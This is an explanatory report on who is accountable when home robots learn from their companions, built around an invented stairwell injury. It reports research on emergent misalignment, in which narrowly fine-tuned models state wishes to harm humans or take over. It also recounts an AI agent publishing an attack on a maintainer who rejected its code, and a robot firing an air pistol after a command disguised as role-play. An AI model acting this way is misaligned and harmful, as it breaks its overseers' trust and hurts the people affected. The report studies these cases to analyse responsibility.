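# Who is responsible for a robot trained by its companions: accountability and human oversight

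## What a socially trained robot is and who is involved

A socially trained robot keeps learning from the people around it after delivery, through demonstration, correction, praise and shared routine. It arrives able to walk, grasp and hold a conversation, and its companions teach it where the cups go, whom to greet and when to keep out of the way. Two robots that leave the factory identical may behave differently a year later because different people have taught them.

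This makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a washing machine floods a flat, responsibility usually falls on either the owner, for how they used it, or the maker, for how they designed it. But several people may have shaped a socially trained robot's behaviour, some at the manufacturer and some in the home. In *Humanoid Factors*, a proposed framework for designing human-shaped robots, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that technical safety covers only part of the problem once robots share social spaces with people. Somebody also has to decide whether the robot should act at all, under whose authority, and what follows when it fails. They add that people read intention and understanding into a human-like body, which affects how people instruct the robot and interpret its mistakes.

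### Three layers of behaviour

The bottom layer is the base model, the trained software the manufacturer supplies before anyone at the place of use teaches the robot anything. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn camera images and sound into movement and speech. Training a model means adjusting those numbers until its output comes close to the training examples.

The manufacturer also later sends out software updates, which may replace the base model entirely while keeping what the household has taught the robot.

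Local training is the layer that makes the robot socially trained. It includes everything the robot learns where it is used, whether that changes its parameters or only its stored memory and instructions. *Physical AI*, a long survey of the field by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), similarly treats pre-training, post-training and continual learning from deployment as separate stages.

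The layers affect each other. Recordings from homes can go back to the manufacturer and be used in the next update. An update also changes the software that reads the household's stored notes. Given a note that Anna likes company in the kitchen, the robot may wait by the door under one version and follow her to the stove under the next, even though nobody at home has changed the note.

### How local training works

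In a demonstration, someone guides the robot's arms by hand or steers it through a headset. The robot records, moment by moment, what its sensors registered and what its joints did. Software then adjusts the parameters until the model, given similar sensor readings, puts out similar movements. Engineers call this imitation learning, and it changes the model. (A simpler system can store the recording and replay it, in which case only the memory grows.)

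Correcting a robot by speech usually takes less computation than retraining it. When someone says "not that drawer, the one below", the robot's language model turns the remark into a line of text, and the system adds that line to the model's input the next time the robot has cutlery to put away. The model's parameters change only if the manufacturer later collects such corrections and trains the model on them.

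Praise can serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the software gives each outcome a number and makes high-scoring actions more likely. A very simple version keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward an action brings in a given kind of situation, and after each attempt moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward *r* that actually came:

*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + α × (*r* − *Q*(old))

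Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot brings an umbrella to the door and its owner says "well done", which the software counts as *r* = 1. With α at 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0, *Q* rises to 0.2 after the first praise, 0.36 after the second and about 0.49 after the third. These values reflect that the owner was pleased, but not why. An alternative that nobody praises stays at 0, and the robot chooses it less and less. Robots with large neural networks use more elaborate rules, but they also come to favour the actions people praise.

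Reward of this kind changes the model's parameters. A designer can get a similar effect without changing them by having the software write "she liked the umbrella" into memory and consult the entry later. The owner at the door could not tell which method the robot used.

Stored memory holds names, faces, mealtimes and rooms that are off limits. The model reads these entries without changing its parameters, so anyone who later wants to check or undo the teaching can open an entry, read it and delete it. Teaching that changes the parameters is harder to check or undo because the change is spread across a great many unlabelled numbers. The surest way to reverse it is to restore an earlier saved copy of the model.

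### What three current robots learn at home

Makers of home robots promise a great deal of learning. Sorted by layer, less of it happens in the home than the advertising suggests.

The American company 1X opened orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid of about 30 kg, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, lists what it can do from the first day: open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Further abilities are to arrive "with every software update", which places them in the manufacturer's layer. The owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide NEO remotely through a chore it cannot yet do, and the company says that NEO learns in the process.

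Smartmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains how these sessions work. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through the robot's cameras. The owner sets the time and has to let the expert in by voice or phone. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour while a human is steering. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. Each session improves NEO's base model, so an owner who books an expert to load the dishwasher is helping 1X train its product and only partly teaching her own robot. 1X says that sharing data is optional, though its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract under which 2026 buyers provide their data.

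Memory appears to make up most of what stays in the home. 1X's product page, *NEO*, distinguishes Redwood, the model that learns and performs chores, from a built-in language model for conversation and a memory that "retains information to personalize your experience". Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone app and a headset, but 1X presents this as remote control and does not claim on the page that the robot learns from it.

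It is hard to establish how much NEO does unaided. In one early press trial described by Smartmania, a human controlled the robot throughout. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A product-liability lawyer writing on the legal site Mondaq puts its autonomy at 60–70% but gives no source. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News, autumn 2026) reports that 1X was still taking pre-orders and cautions that its planned delivery dates are not evidence of widespread use.

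Praise matters most in the Familiar, a bear-like, four-legged companion robot about the size of a small dog. It is made by Familiar Machines & Magic, the new company of Colin Angle, who co-founded the firm behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Angle told Koetsier, in *Roomba CEO’s new home robot*, that the robot "learns what behaviors get positive reactions and adapts". It also adjusts if something displeases the user, whom the company calls the "guardian". A simulated emotional state and a memory feed a system that sets goals about once a second, and a faster model turns the goals into movement. *Inside Colin Angle’s bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) describes an underlying behaviour engine, trained on thousands of short narrative scenes, that picks a response according to personality, memory and the situation. Based on that description, the guardian's approval may well change the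 engine's inputs without changing the engine itself, though neither account settles this.

Angle says that all the computing runs on the robot and that no video or audio streams to the cloud, which makes a remote operator like 1X's unlikely. The robot is still a prototype, and Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, expects it to go on sale in 2027 and presents its abilities as the makers' claims. Outsiders cannot check how much a household's approval shapes the robot until they have lived with one.

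For Figure 03, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, "learning from people" has yet another meaning. Figure's announcement promises a robot that can "learn directly from people" and describes a wireless link over which the entire fleet uploads data for continuous learning, but it describes no way for a household to teach its own robot. Most of the people the robot learns from are strangers to the household. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, paid contributors have uploaded over 16 million videos to train Helix, the model that controls Figure's robots. The Mondaq article asserts that Figure 03 "learns in real time", again without a source.

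In its latest test, reported in September 2026, Figure had a robot tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes it had never entered, without any local training. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure used one fixed version of the new Helix 2.5 for each task and adjusted no parameters for any home, whereas the earlier Helix 02 had depended on data from the places where the robot would work. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without human intervention for safety. The model pretrained on the videos succeeded in 56% of attempts, against 9% for an otherwise identical model without that pretraining. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked these company figures. Helix 2.5 is a research result and is not for sale.

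If that approach keeps improving, households will have less need to teach robots chores. They will probably have more influence over manners and habits, such as whom the robot greets, where it stands and whom it lets past.

### The parties

The manufacturer makes the robot, trains the base model and sends the updates. Several firms often share this work. The lawyer on Mondaq distinguishes the hardware maker, the AI model developer and the company that combines their work into a product, and expects it to be difficult to determine which is at fault. This report uses "manufacturer" for all of them where the difference does not matter. The term also includes remote operators such as 1X's experts, since they work for the company even while steering a robot in someone's home.

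A trainer is a person who deliberately and repeatedly shapes the robot's behaviour through local training. A guest who praises the robot once is not a trainer, although the software may count the praise as feedback.

The keeper possesses the robot and decides where it goes and what it may do, but need not own it. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* explains that subscribers to NEO can return the robot to 1X at the end of the term. Until then, they are its keepers. A keeper can also be an organisation, such as a care home.

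Bystanders, such as neighbours, couriers and visiting relatives, meet the robot in a shared space but did not choose to train or keep it. They typically know the least about what it has learned. The community is the group whose space the robot shares, such as the residents of a building or the staff and patients of a ward. It may or may not have rules and someone to hear complaints.

One person can hold more than one of these roles. In a small household, the same person is often the owner, the keeper and the only trainer.

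### Five things "responsible" can mean

People who argue about who is responsible for a robot often mean different things by "responsible". At least five relations need to be kept separate, because proving one does not prove the others.

- To *cause* harm is to do something without which the harm would not have happened. A child who calls the robot into a dark hallway helps to cause the collision there and has done nothing wrong.
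- To *have a duty* is to be bound to do or avoid something, whether or not harm follows. A keeper who learns that the robot's knee gives way on ramps ought to keep it off ramps, including on the days when it would have stayed upright.
- To be *to blame* is to be morally responsible for a bad outcome, a fitting target of blame for it. A trainer who teaches the robot to bump into people for a laugh is to blame when a guest falls over.
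- To be *accountable* is to owe an explanation to those affected and to accept the consequences. The director of a care home owes an injured patient an account of what the robot did, even if she neither chose it nor taught it.
- To be *liable* is to have a legal duty to pay for harm, with or without blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for a burn from a faulty battery that its inspectors could not have caught.

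Strict liability is a legal duty to pay that does not depend on proof of fault. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for another's wrong, as employers do for employees. Which of these fits a robot depends on rules that differ for products, animals and people.

### The stairwell case

The following case is invented. It combines features that the real products have separately: a body as heavy as NEO's, regular updates from the manufacturer, and learning from approval, as Angle describes.

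Three members of a 40-person housing cooperative buy a 30 kg robot and train it for 14 months. When it blocks the way of a parcel thief, they praise it. Later a resident complains that the robot has blocked a courier, and nobody acts on the complaint. Two weeks after an update from the manufacturer, the robot blocks a resident's visiting mother on the stairs. She steps back, falls and breaks her wrist.

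The three buyers are the robot's trainers and keepers. The cooperative is the community, and its other 37 members share the stairs with a robot they neither bought nor trained. The mother and the courier are bystanders. Before the injury, one person gave a warning after seeing the robot stop someone who had every right to be there. When the robot later moved to block the mother, she stepped back and fell. The facts fit more than one explanation for why it blocked her: the praise for stopping the thief, the update two weeks earlier, or the updated software acting on what the robot had learned from that praise.

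## How social training can lead to harm, and how the cause is traced

The robot in the stairwell case blocked a resident's mother, although nobody had taught it to. Teaching can have unintended effects, and it can lead to harm in at least four ways, several of which may occur in the same robot.

### Praise that spreads too far

The formula in the previous section kept a separate estimate *Q* for each kind of situation. A robot that learned only in that way would know nothing about situations it had never met, so practical systems carry lessons over to similar ones. A simple method describes each scene by a few features, gives every feature a weight *w*, and adds up the weights of the features present:

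*Q* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

After each reward, every weight in the sum moves by α × (*r* − *Q*).

Suppose the software describes the parcel thief by four features: an unfamiliar face, in the stairwell, holding a parcel, heading for the exit. All the weights start at 0, α is 0.1, and each of the three buyers praises the robot once for blocking him. The first praise raises each weight to 0.1 and *Q* to 0.4. After the third, each weight is 0.196 and *Q* is 0.78. The buyers are pleased that the robot prevented a theft, but no feature represents theft, so their praise raises the weights of the four features that were present. The courier shares three of these features with the thief, and the visiting mother shares two.

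| Person on the stairs | Features shared with the thief | *Q* for blocking after three praises | *Q* after one later correction over the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 4 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Courier | 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mother | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

If the robot blocks anyone whose *Q* is above 0.5, it stops the courier and lets the mother pass. If an update then lowers the threshold to 0.3, perhaps because customers found the robot hesitant, it blocks the mother too. A new robot with the same update still has a *Q* of 0 for everybody and blocks nobody, so the manufacturer could test it for a week without finding the problem.

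The last column of the table shows what would have changed if someone had acted on the complaint. If someone had told the robot off for blocking the courier, and the software had counted that as a reward of 0, the mother's figure would have dropped below even the new threshold. These numbers are invented. The same spread is harder to notice in a real robot because a neural network forms its own features, and nobody can read them off a list.

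### Trainers' habits learned as the community's rules

Because a robot cannot look up what 40 people expect of each other on the stairs, it has to infer this from what the people around it say and do, mostly those who talk to it.

Early norm-learning robots depended on very few people. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught a two-armed Baxter robot who owned which objects and what it could do with them. When the robot was about to throw an object away, Tan told it to stop, and it later refused when Brawer asked it to discard the same object. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a Pepper robot through ten rooms on a university campus. In each room it asked at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could talk loudly there, and one experimenter typed the answers. The robot's rules,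 such as not talking loudly in libraries, were therefore one person's opinions. A single answer made it completely certain of a rule, and only a conflicting answer in another room of the same kind made it less certain.

Language models can also watch how people behave, and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they learn from it. The paper gives the example of a care robot that has to learn a home's unwritten rules from staff and residents. The test takes place in a simulated grid world with ten layouts, including a café and a clothing store. A newcomer joins an established group that follows an unstated norm. There are six to ten agents in total, and the newcomer has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

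The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training. Twelve restrict where an agent may go, eleven govern how or when it moves (such as the direction in which it must circulate), sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven settle who may take which seat or door. An agent can always break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks it for one step, and the newcomer loses points for its own violations. At least one background agent breaks the norm during the learning period, so there is always a violation to learn from.

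The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step the model receives the scene, the previous ten steps and a record of the violations so far. It chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm. The researchers then freeze that belief and run 300 test episodes with new starting positions and goals, half on the familiar layout and half on an unfamiliar one. The shortest route always violates the norm. A "joint success" means the newcomer finished both errands without any violations.

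| Newcomer | Joint success, familiar layout (%) | Joint success, new layout (%) | Errands completed, familiar layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
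| Reinforcement learner, better of two versions | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but it is a poor measure of how the average person performs, because 50 participants tried two norms each and Li and colleagues report the best performance on each of 25 norms. Comparing the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. The model succeeds about nine times in ten when told the rule, but fewer than five times in ten when it has to work the rule out. Results also varied with the type of norm. Opus 5 scored 66.7% on queues but only 30.3% on seats and doors, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8% on queues and 48.5% on seats and doors.

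The stronger models improved their beliefs during about the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although the red marks kept appearing. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from other agents' correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it must keep a certain distance from agents of other groups. It watched 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief and dropped it only when it was itself penalised. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, either alone or together with their own mistakes. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms raised its joint success on other norms of the same type from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching.

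When the researchers gave every background agent an unrelated habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, which is evidence against the idea that models confuse habits with rules. However, the distraction kept it from scoring perfectly on two of the eight norms. NormGym also uses a red X to distinguish a rule from a habit. A real staircase has no such mark, sanctions may come a day late or go to the wrong person, and rules change.

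In the stairwell case, 37 residents walk past the robot every day and let people through. If the robot learns as these models do, it learns little from their example and much more from what happens to it directly, which comes mostly from three people who liked to see it block strangers. The courier incident led one person to complain to another, but the complaint never reached the robot. Judging by the NormGym scores, somebody should have told the robot the rule.

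### Lessons nobody meant to give

Bystanders also train the robot. Children laugh when it shuffles into their path, and if the software counts laughter as approval, the robot becomes more likely to do it again. People stepping aside is a more troublesome signal. Suppose the robot earns reward for reaching the landing quickly. Each time someone steps aside out of caution or politeness, the robot arrives sooner, and the software raises its estimate of the reward for walking straight at people.

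*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback can be contradictory and can change over time, even when people give it deliberately to guide a robot. It also reviews evidence that people often treat a physical robot as a social being with intentions. People who do so will smile at the robot, scold it and humour it without thinking of this as training.

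A designer could let the robot learn only from people it recognises. That would exclude the children's laughter, but also the courier's protest, and would make the robot's behaviour depend more on its trainers' habits.

The best-known case of teaching by strangers is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that adapted to its conversations there. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Not all of the offensive posts were learned, because users could also get Tay to repeat a sentence word for word. Unlike residents who step aside on the stairs, many of Tay's users were teaching it deliberately.

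### Narrow training with wide effects

The fourth route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming examples that contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also answered questions unrelated to programming with statements that it wanted to harm humans or take over the world. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

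How often misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions the team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do if betrayed by someone they trusted. After training on secure code, a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it wrote that the speaker would fetch a gun.

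The effect was confirmed in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one of the two runs. The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, the last harmless checkpoint had already reached at least 90% of the coding skill, so stopping there would have avoided the problem with little loss of skill. A home robot that runs its model on board, as Angle says the Familiar does, probably uses one with far fewer than 200 billion parameters.

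A model's size gives little protection, though, when the training examples are closer to ordinary life. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result of about 42% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Insecure code may just be less likely to trigger misalignment in smaller models.

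Researchers also disagree about how real the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but most of that recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models switched back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the examples changed. The experimenters concluded that some reported misalignment may come from accidents of the data and the measurement method.

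In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out such accidents. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls' rates of bad behaviour stayed close to zero, which suggests that the content of the bad answers causes the effect, not fine-tuning itself. But each combination had only one training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that results can differ from run to run. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways, so an investigator could not tell from a single misalignment score whether a robot had become more deceitful or more dangerous.

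Some of the cause may be in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity already present in the original model. When the experimenters removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none. When they added it to the original model, misalignment appeared without any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. If this account holds up, a lesson taught at home can trigger something that was already in the original model.

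All of these experiments used language models and text, not robots or household praise, so applying their results to the stairwell case is a guess. Two findings that Schreiber and Goldstein cite make it somewhat more plausible. Taylor and colleagues saw broad misalignment in models that had learned to game the scoring of harmless tasks, which is similar to a robot learning to please its owner instead of doing the chore. Afonin and colleagues got misaligned answers in 2–17% of cases just by placing bad medical or security examples in the model's input, though examples of insecure code had no effect. A robot that stores its lessons as notes, without changing its parameters, may therefore still be at risk.

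### Can people bring up a robot like a child?

People who live with a learning robot may come to feel that they are raising it. The comparison matters because parents get some of the credit and blame for how their children turn out.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the idea that treating a machine kindly is enough to make it kind. He called this the "detached lever fallacy". A lever in a ship's cockpit turns the ship because of the machinery behind it, and does nothing if someone breaks it off and carries it home. He argued that parental kindness similarly works on children because they inherit brains that evolved to respond to it, and software has no such machinery unless somebody builds it. He accepted that a machine's surroundings affect what it becomes, but only in the ways its designers arranged. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner learns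 the floor plan of its home but isn't changed by the family's affection. In a later exchange, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he applied the argument to current AI and added that getting a few of the child's mechanisms right would still not be enough.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue for a form of upbringing for language models. Developers today first train a model on a vast amount of text and then correct its behaviour, which the paper compares to putting lipstick on a pig. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues would instead have existing language models rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who reads the books, talks with teachers and relatives, and meets simple ideas before hard ones, so that the model learns values and knowledge together. They report no experiment, and they concede that somebody must choose the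 values, that a model raised this way may be harder to adapt to other uses, and that the method may not solve the problem alone.

The two sides disagree about whether the right training data can build the missing mechanisms. The persona experiments give Aydin and colleagues some encouragement. If a model has absorbed from human writing a cluster of traits that change together, then training can shift at least those traits as a group. So far, though, the experiments mostly show how easily narrow training changes them for the worse.

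Neither position gives the people at home the role of parents. Aydin and colleagues want values to be formed during the manufacturer's first round of training. The household trains the robot last, at a stage when they think training instills values only superficially. On Yudkowsky's argument, the three buyers could influence their robot with praise only through channels the manufacturer had built, because the manufacturer decided what counted as praise and how widely its lessons would apply.

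### Recorded incidents

An incident from February 2026 shows that very little teaching can lead to harm, in this case to a man's reputation. A software agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. According to Shambaugh, the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. The operator had given the agent a personality file, which included an instruction to stand its ground. An agent of this type can edit such a file itself, so it is hard to establish who taught it what.

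The cases with physical contact look different. At a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China, a Unitree G1 humanoid in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show. He was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that his parents said staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous; RT is a Russian state outlet. Engineers described the robot as working "as intended", according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). *Robot bailarín patea a un niño durante una presentación*, from the small Mexican news site Peñasco Digital, adds that the robot kept dancing after the kick. That fits a stored routine of dance and martial-arts moves. Someone prepared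 the routine, though none of these reports names that person, and someone let a child stand within the robot's reach.

*Robot 'nổi loạn' tại ngày hội thể thao trường học*, a Vietnamese report from Soha, describes a separate mishap at a school sports day in Xinjiang. Pupils ran onto the field to dance with a robot, which tripped, fell and kicked out from the ground until its operator carried it away. Nobody was hurt. In March, a Unitree robot spinning on a stage in Shaanxi province struck a boy in the face with its arm. *Robotica, intelligenza artificiale e danni collaterali*, from the Italian commentary site Scenari Economici, mentions another G1 that lost its balance at a show and broke a man's nose. In all three cases the robot was performing, and the reports mention no teaching by companions.

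The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard mentions a robot "shocking an elderly woman in Macau". This probably means the robot frightened her, since Soha reports that police detained a robot for scaring an elderly woman, and neither report mentions an injury. Francis Fong, honorary president of a Hong Kong technology federation, told The Standard that an out-of-control robot had stepped on his foot in the city and that it felt like a hammer blow. The article gives no date or cause, and nothing in it suggests that anyone had trained the robot to do it.

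In an American experiment that comes closer to social influence, a robot called Max fired an air pistol at its owner because the command was disguised as role-play. But the command prompted a single act and taught the robot nothing lasting, and one sentence on Scenari Economici, a commentary site, is weak evidence for the incident.

None of these reports traces a physical injury to social training. This is only weak evidence that such training is safe, because few robots that learn at home are in use yet, and news reports of accidents rarely explain why the robot moved as it did.

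### Replaying the stairwell scene

With good records, an investigator could test the explanations for the stairwell accident. Suppose the robot logged all its sensor readings in the seconds before it moved, and that copies of the old software, the update and the household's training survive. The investigator uses these copies to assemble four versions of the robot and replays the logged scene 100 times on each, because the software's choices are partly random. A replay counts as a block if the robot chooses to move into the visitor's path.

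| Blocks in 100 replays | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Without household training | 2 | 4 |
| With household training | 35 | 71 |

The full combination produces 69 more blocks than the base model. Training alone adds 33 and the update alone adds 2. If the two had merely added up, the robot would have blocked the visitor 2 + 33 + 2 = 37 times. The remaining 34 blocks come from the interaction:

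71 − 35 − 4 + 2 = 34

The earlier example with the lowered threshold follows this pattern. The update has little effect on an untrained robot but a large effect on one that has already learned to be wary of strangers.

To divide all 69 blocks between the two causes, the investigator has to decide how to assign those 34. One way is to count the causes in the order they occurred. Training came first and raised the count from 2 to 35, so it gets 33. The update then raised the count from 35 to 71, so it gets 36. If the causes are counted in the opposite order, the update gets 2 and training gets 67. A lawyer for the trainers would prefer the first calculation, and one for the manufacturer the second.

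The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging over both orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

Training: (33 + 67) / 2 = 50

Update: (36 + 2) / 2 = 19

Each cause's share equals its separate effect plus half of the interaction. With only 100 replays of each version, chance could shift either share by about 7 points up or down, and the interaction by about 14. The finding that training contributed more than the update would still hold, but a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

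The figures 50 and 19 are not shares of blame. They depend on splitting the interaction equally, a convention for fairness between players who count alike, which does not take into account who behaved badly. The same table gives different figures for how many blocks would not have happened without a given cause. The updated robot blocks the visitor only 4 times when it has no household training, so at least 67 of the 71 blocks needed the training. By the same reasoning, at least 36 needed the update. These two figures add up to more than 71 because many of the blocks needed both.

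The calculation also assigns numbers to layers of software, which do not correspond neatly to people. The 50 for "training" includes both the buyers' praise and the manufacturer's decision about how far praise should spread. The 19 for the update might reflect reasonable work or a skipped test. Whether anyone is to blame for an outcome that nobody foresaw is a separate question. The outcome in the table is also only the block, because the replay ends when the robot makes its choice, before the mother steps back and falls.

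A fifth version would test the trainers' conduct more directly. The investigator could add one lesson to the household's training, a clear "no" on the day the robot stopped the courier, and run the scene another 100 times. If the count fell from 71 to 10, that would be good evidence that acting on the complaint would probably have spared the visitor. If it stayed near 71, the missed chance to retrain the robot would matter less, though the complaint would still have been a warning to keep the robot off the stairs.

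## Whether anyone is to blame when nobody foresaw the harm

A replay could show that the robot blocked the visiting mother because of both the buyers' praise and the manufacturer's update. She might still want to know whose fault it was. The three buyers wished her no harm, the manufacturer's engineers had never heard of the building, and nobody predicted that the robot would step in front of her.

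### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept that a person who helped cause a harm is to blame for it only if two further conditions are met. The control condition is that the person had some control over whether the harm happened. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, that their conduct could lead to it. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) traces both conditions to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or in ignorance.

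The control and knowledge required for blame are both less strict than they sound. Nobody controls everything an action depends on, so partial control has to be enough. Porter also counts indirect control, such as lifting a paralysed arm with a machine. Ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have known better. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) points out that a driver who runs a red light because she never learned the rule is still to blame for the resulting crash, because drivers have a duty to know the rule.

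### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, which come with manuals describing what they will do. Someone who runs a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. We blame the person who lit it if it sets fire to the curtains, but the maker if it explodes. But no manual can describe what a learning machine will do after a year in somebody's home.

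His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
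4. People will use such machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot do many of the jobs society wants done.
5. Society will therefore face harms that seem to call for blame, with nobody who deserves it.

One of Matthias's examples comes close to a socially trained robot. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, could learn words and new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Sony built the dog and the child's parents switched it on, but none of them chose the gallop. Matthias doesn't regard it as an ordinary defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

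Much of the later debate concerns weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument in 2007 to oppose autonomous military robots. Oimann (2023) surveys the replies and groups them by whether the writers think the problem can be solved. A household robot raises the same problem with lower stakes, but in a setting with much less discipline and no chain of command.

### Losing control on purpose

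Suppose a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that he is responsible because he knew he might have a seizure, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and chose to drive anyway. The chapter takes the same view of people who decide to use autonomous weapons, and compares them to an army officer who arms a child soldier. The officer cannot control what the child does next, but we still blame him if the child kills civilians. Himmelreich (2019) likewise rejects the claim that commanders have too little control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm those weapons cause.

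The three buyers had this earlier kind of control. They could not have stopped the robot in the second before it moved, but on any day in 14 months they could have kept it off the stairs. The manufacturer could have made sure that praise never taught the robot to obstruct people.

A defender of the gap can answer that the driver is to blame because he knew he might have a seizure. If this had been his first seizure, nobody would blame him for the crash. The example shows that losing control does not excuse a person who foresaw it, but it does not settle whether anyone is to blame when nobody could have foreseen it. The chapter concedes that there may be a gap where the consequences are unforeseeable.

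Marc Champagne makes a stronger reply in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). He argues that if a robot is truly autonomous, its decisions are no longer connected to its makers in the way blame requires, and even a morally perfect company would have no control over what it did. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he accepts that nobody has built such a robot yet. A robot that blocks people because praise raised a few weights is not autonomous in that sense, so the people who made or trained it cannot use this defence.

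### How much foresight is enough

Nobody could have predicted that the robot would injure this woman on this day, but it is much less clear that an injury of this kind could not have been predicted. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame. The occupant of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit someone, but knows that cars hit cyclists and should consider that possibility.

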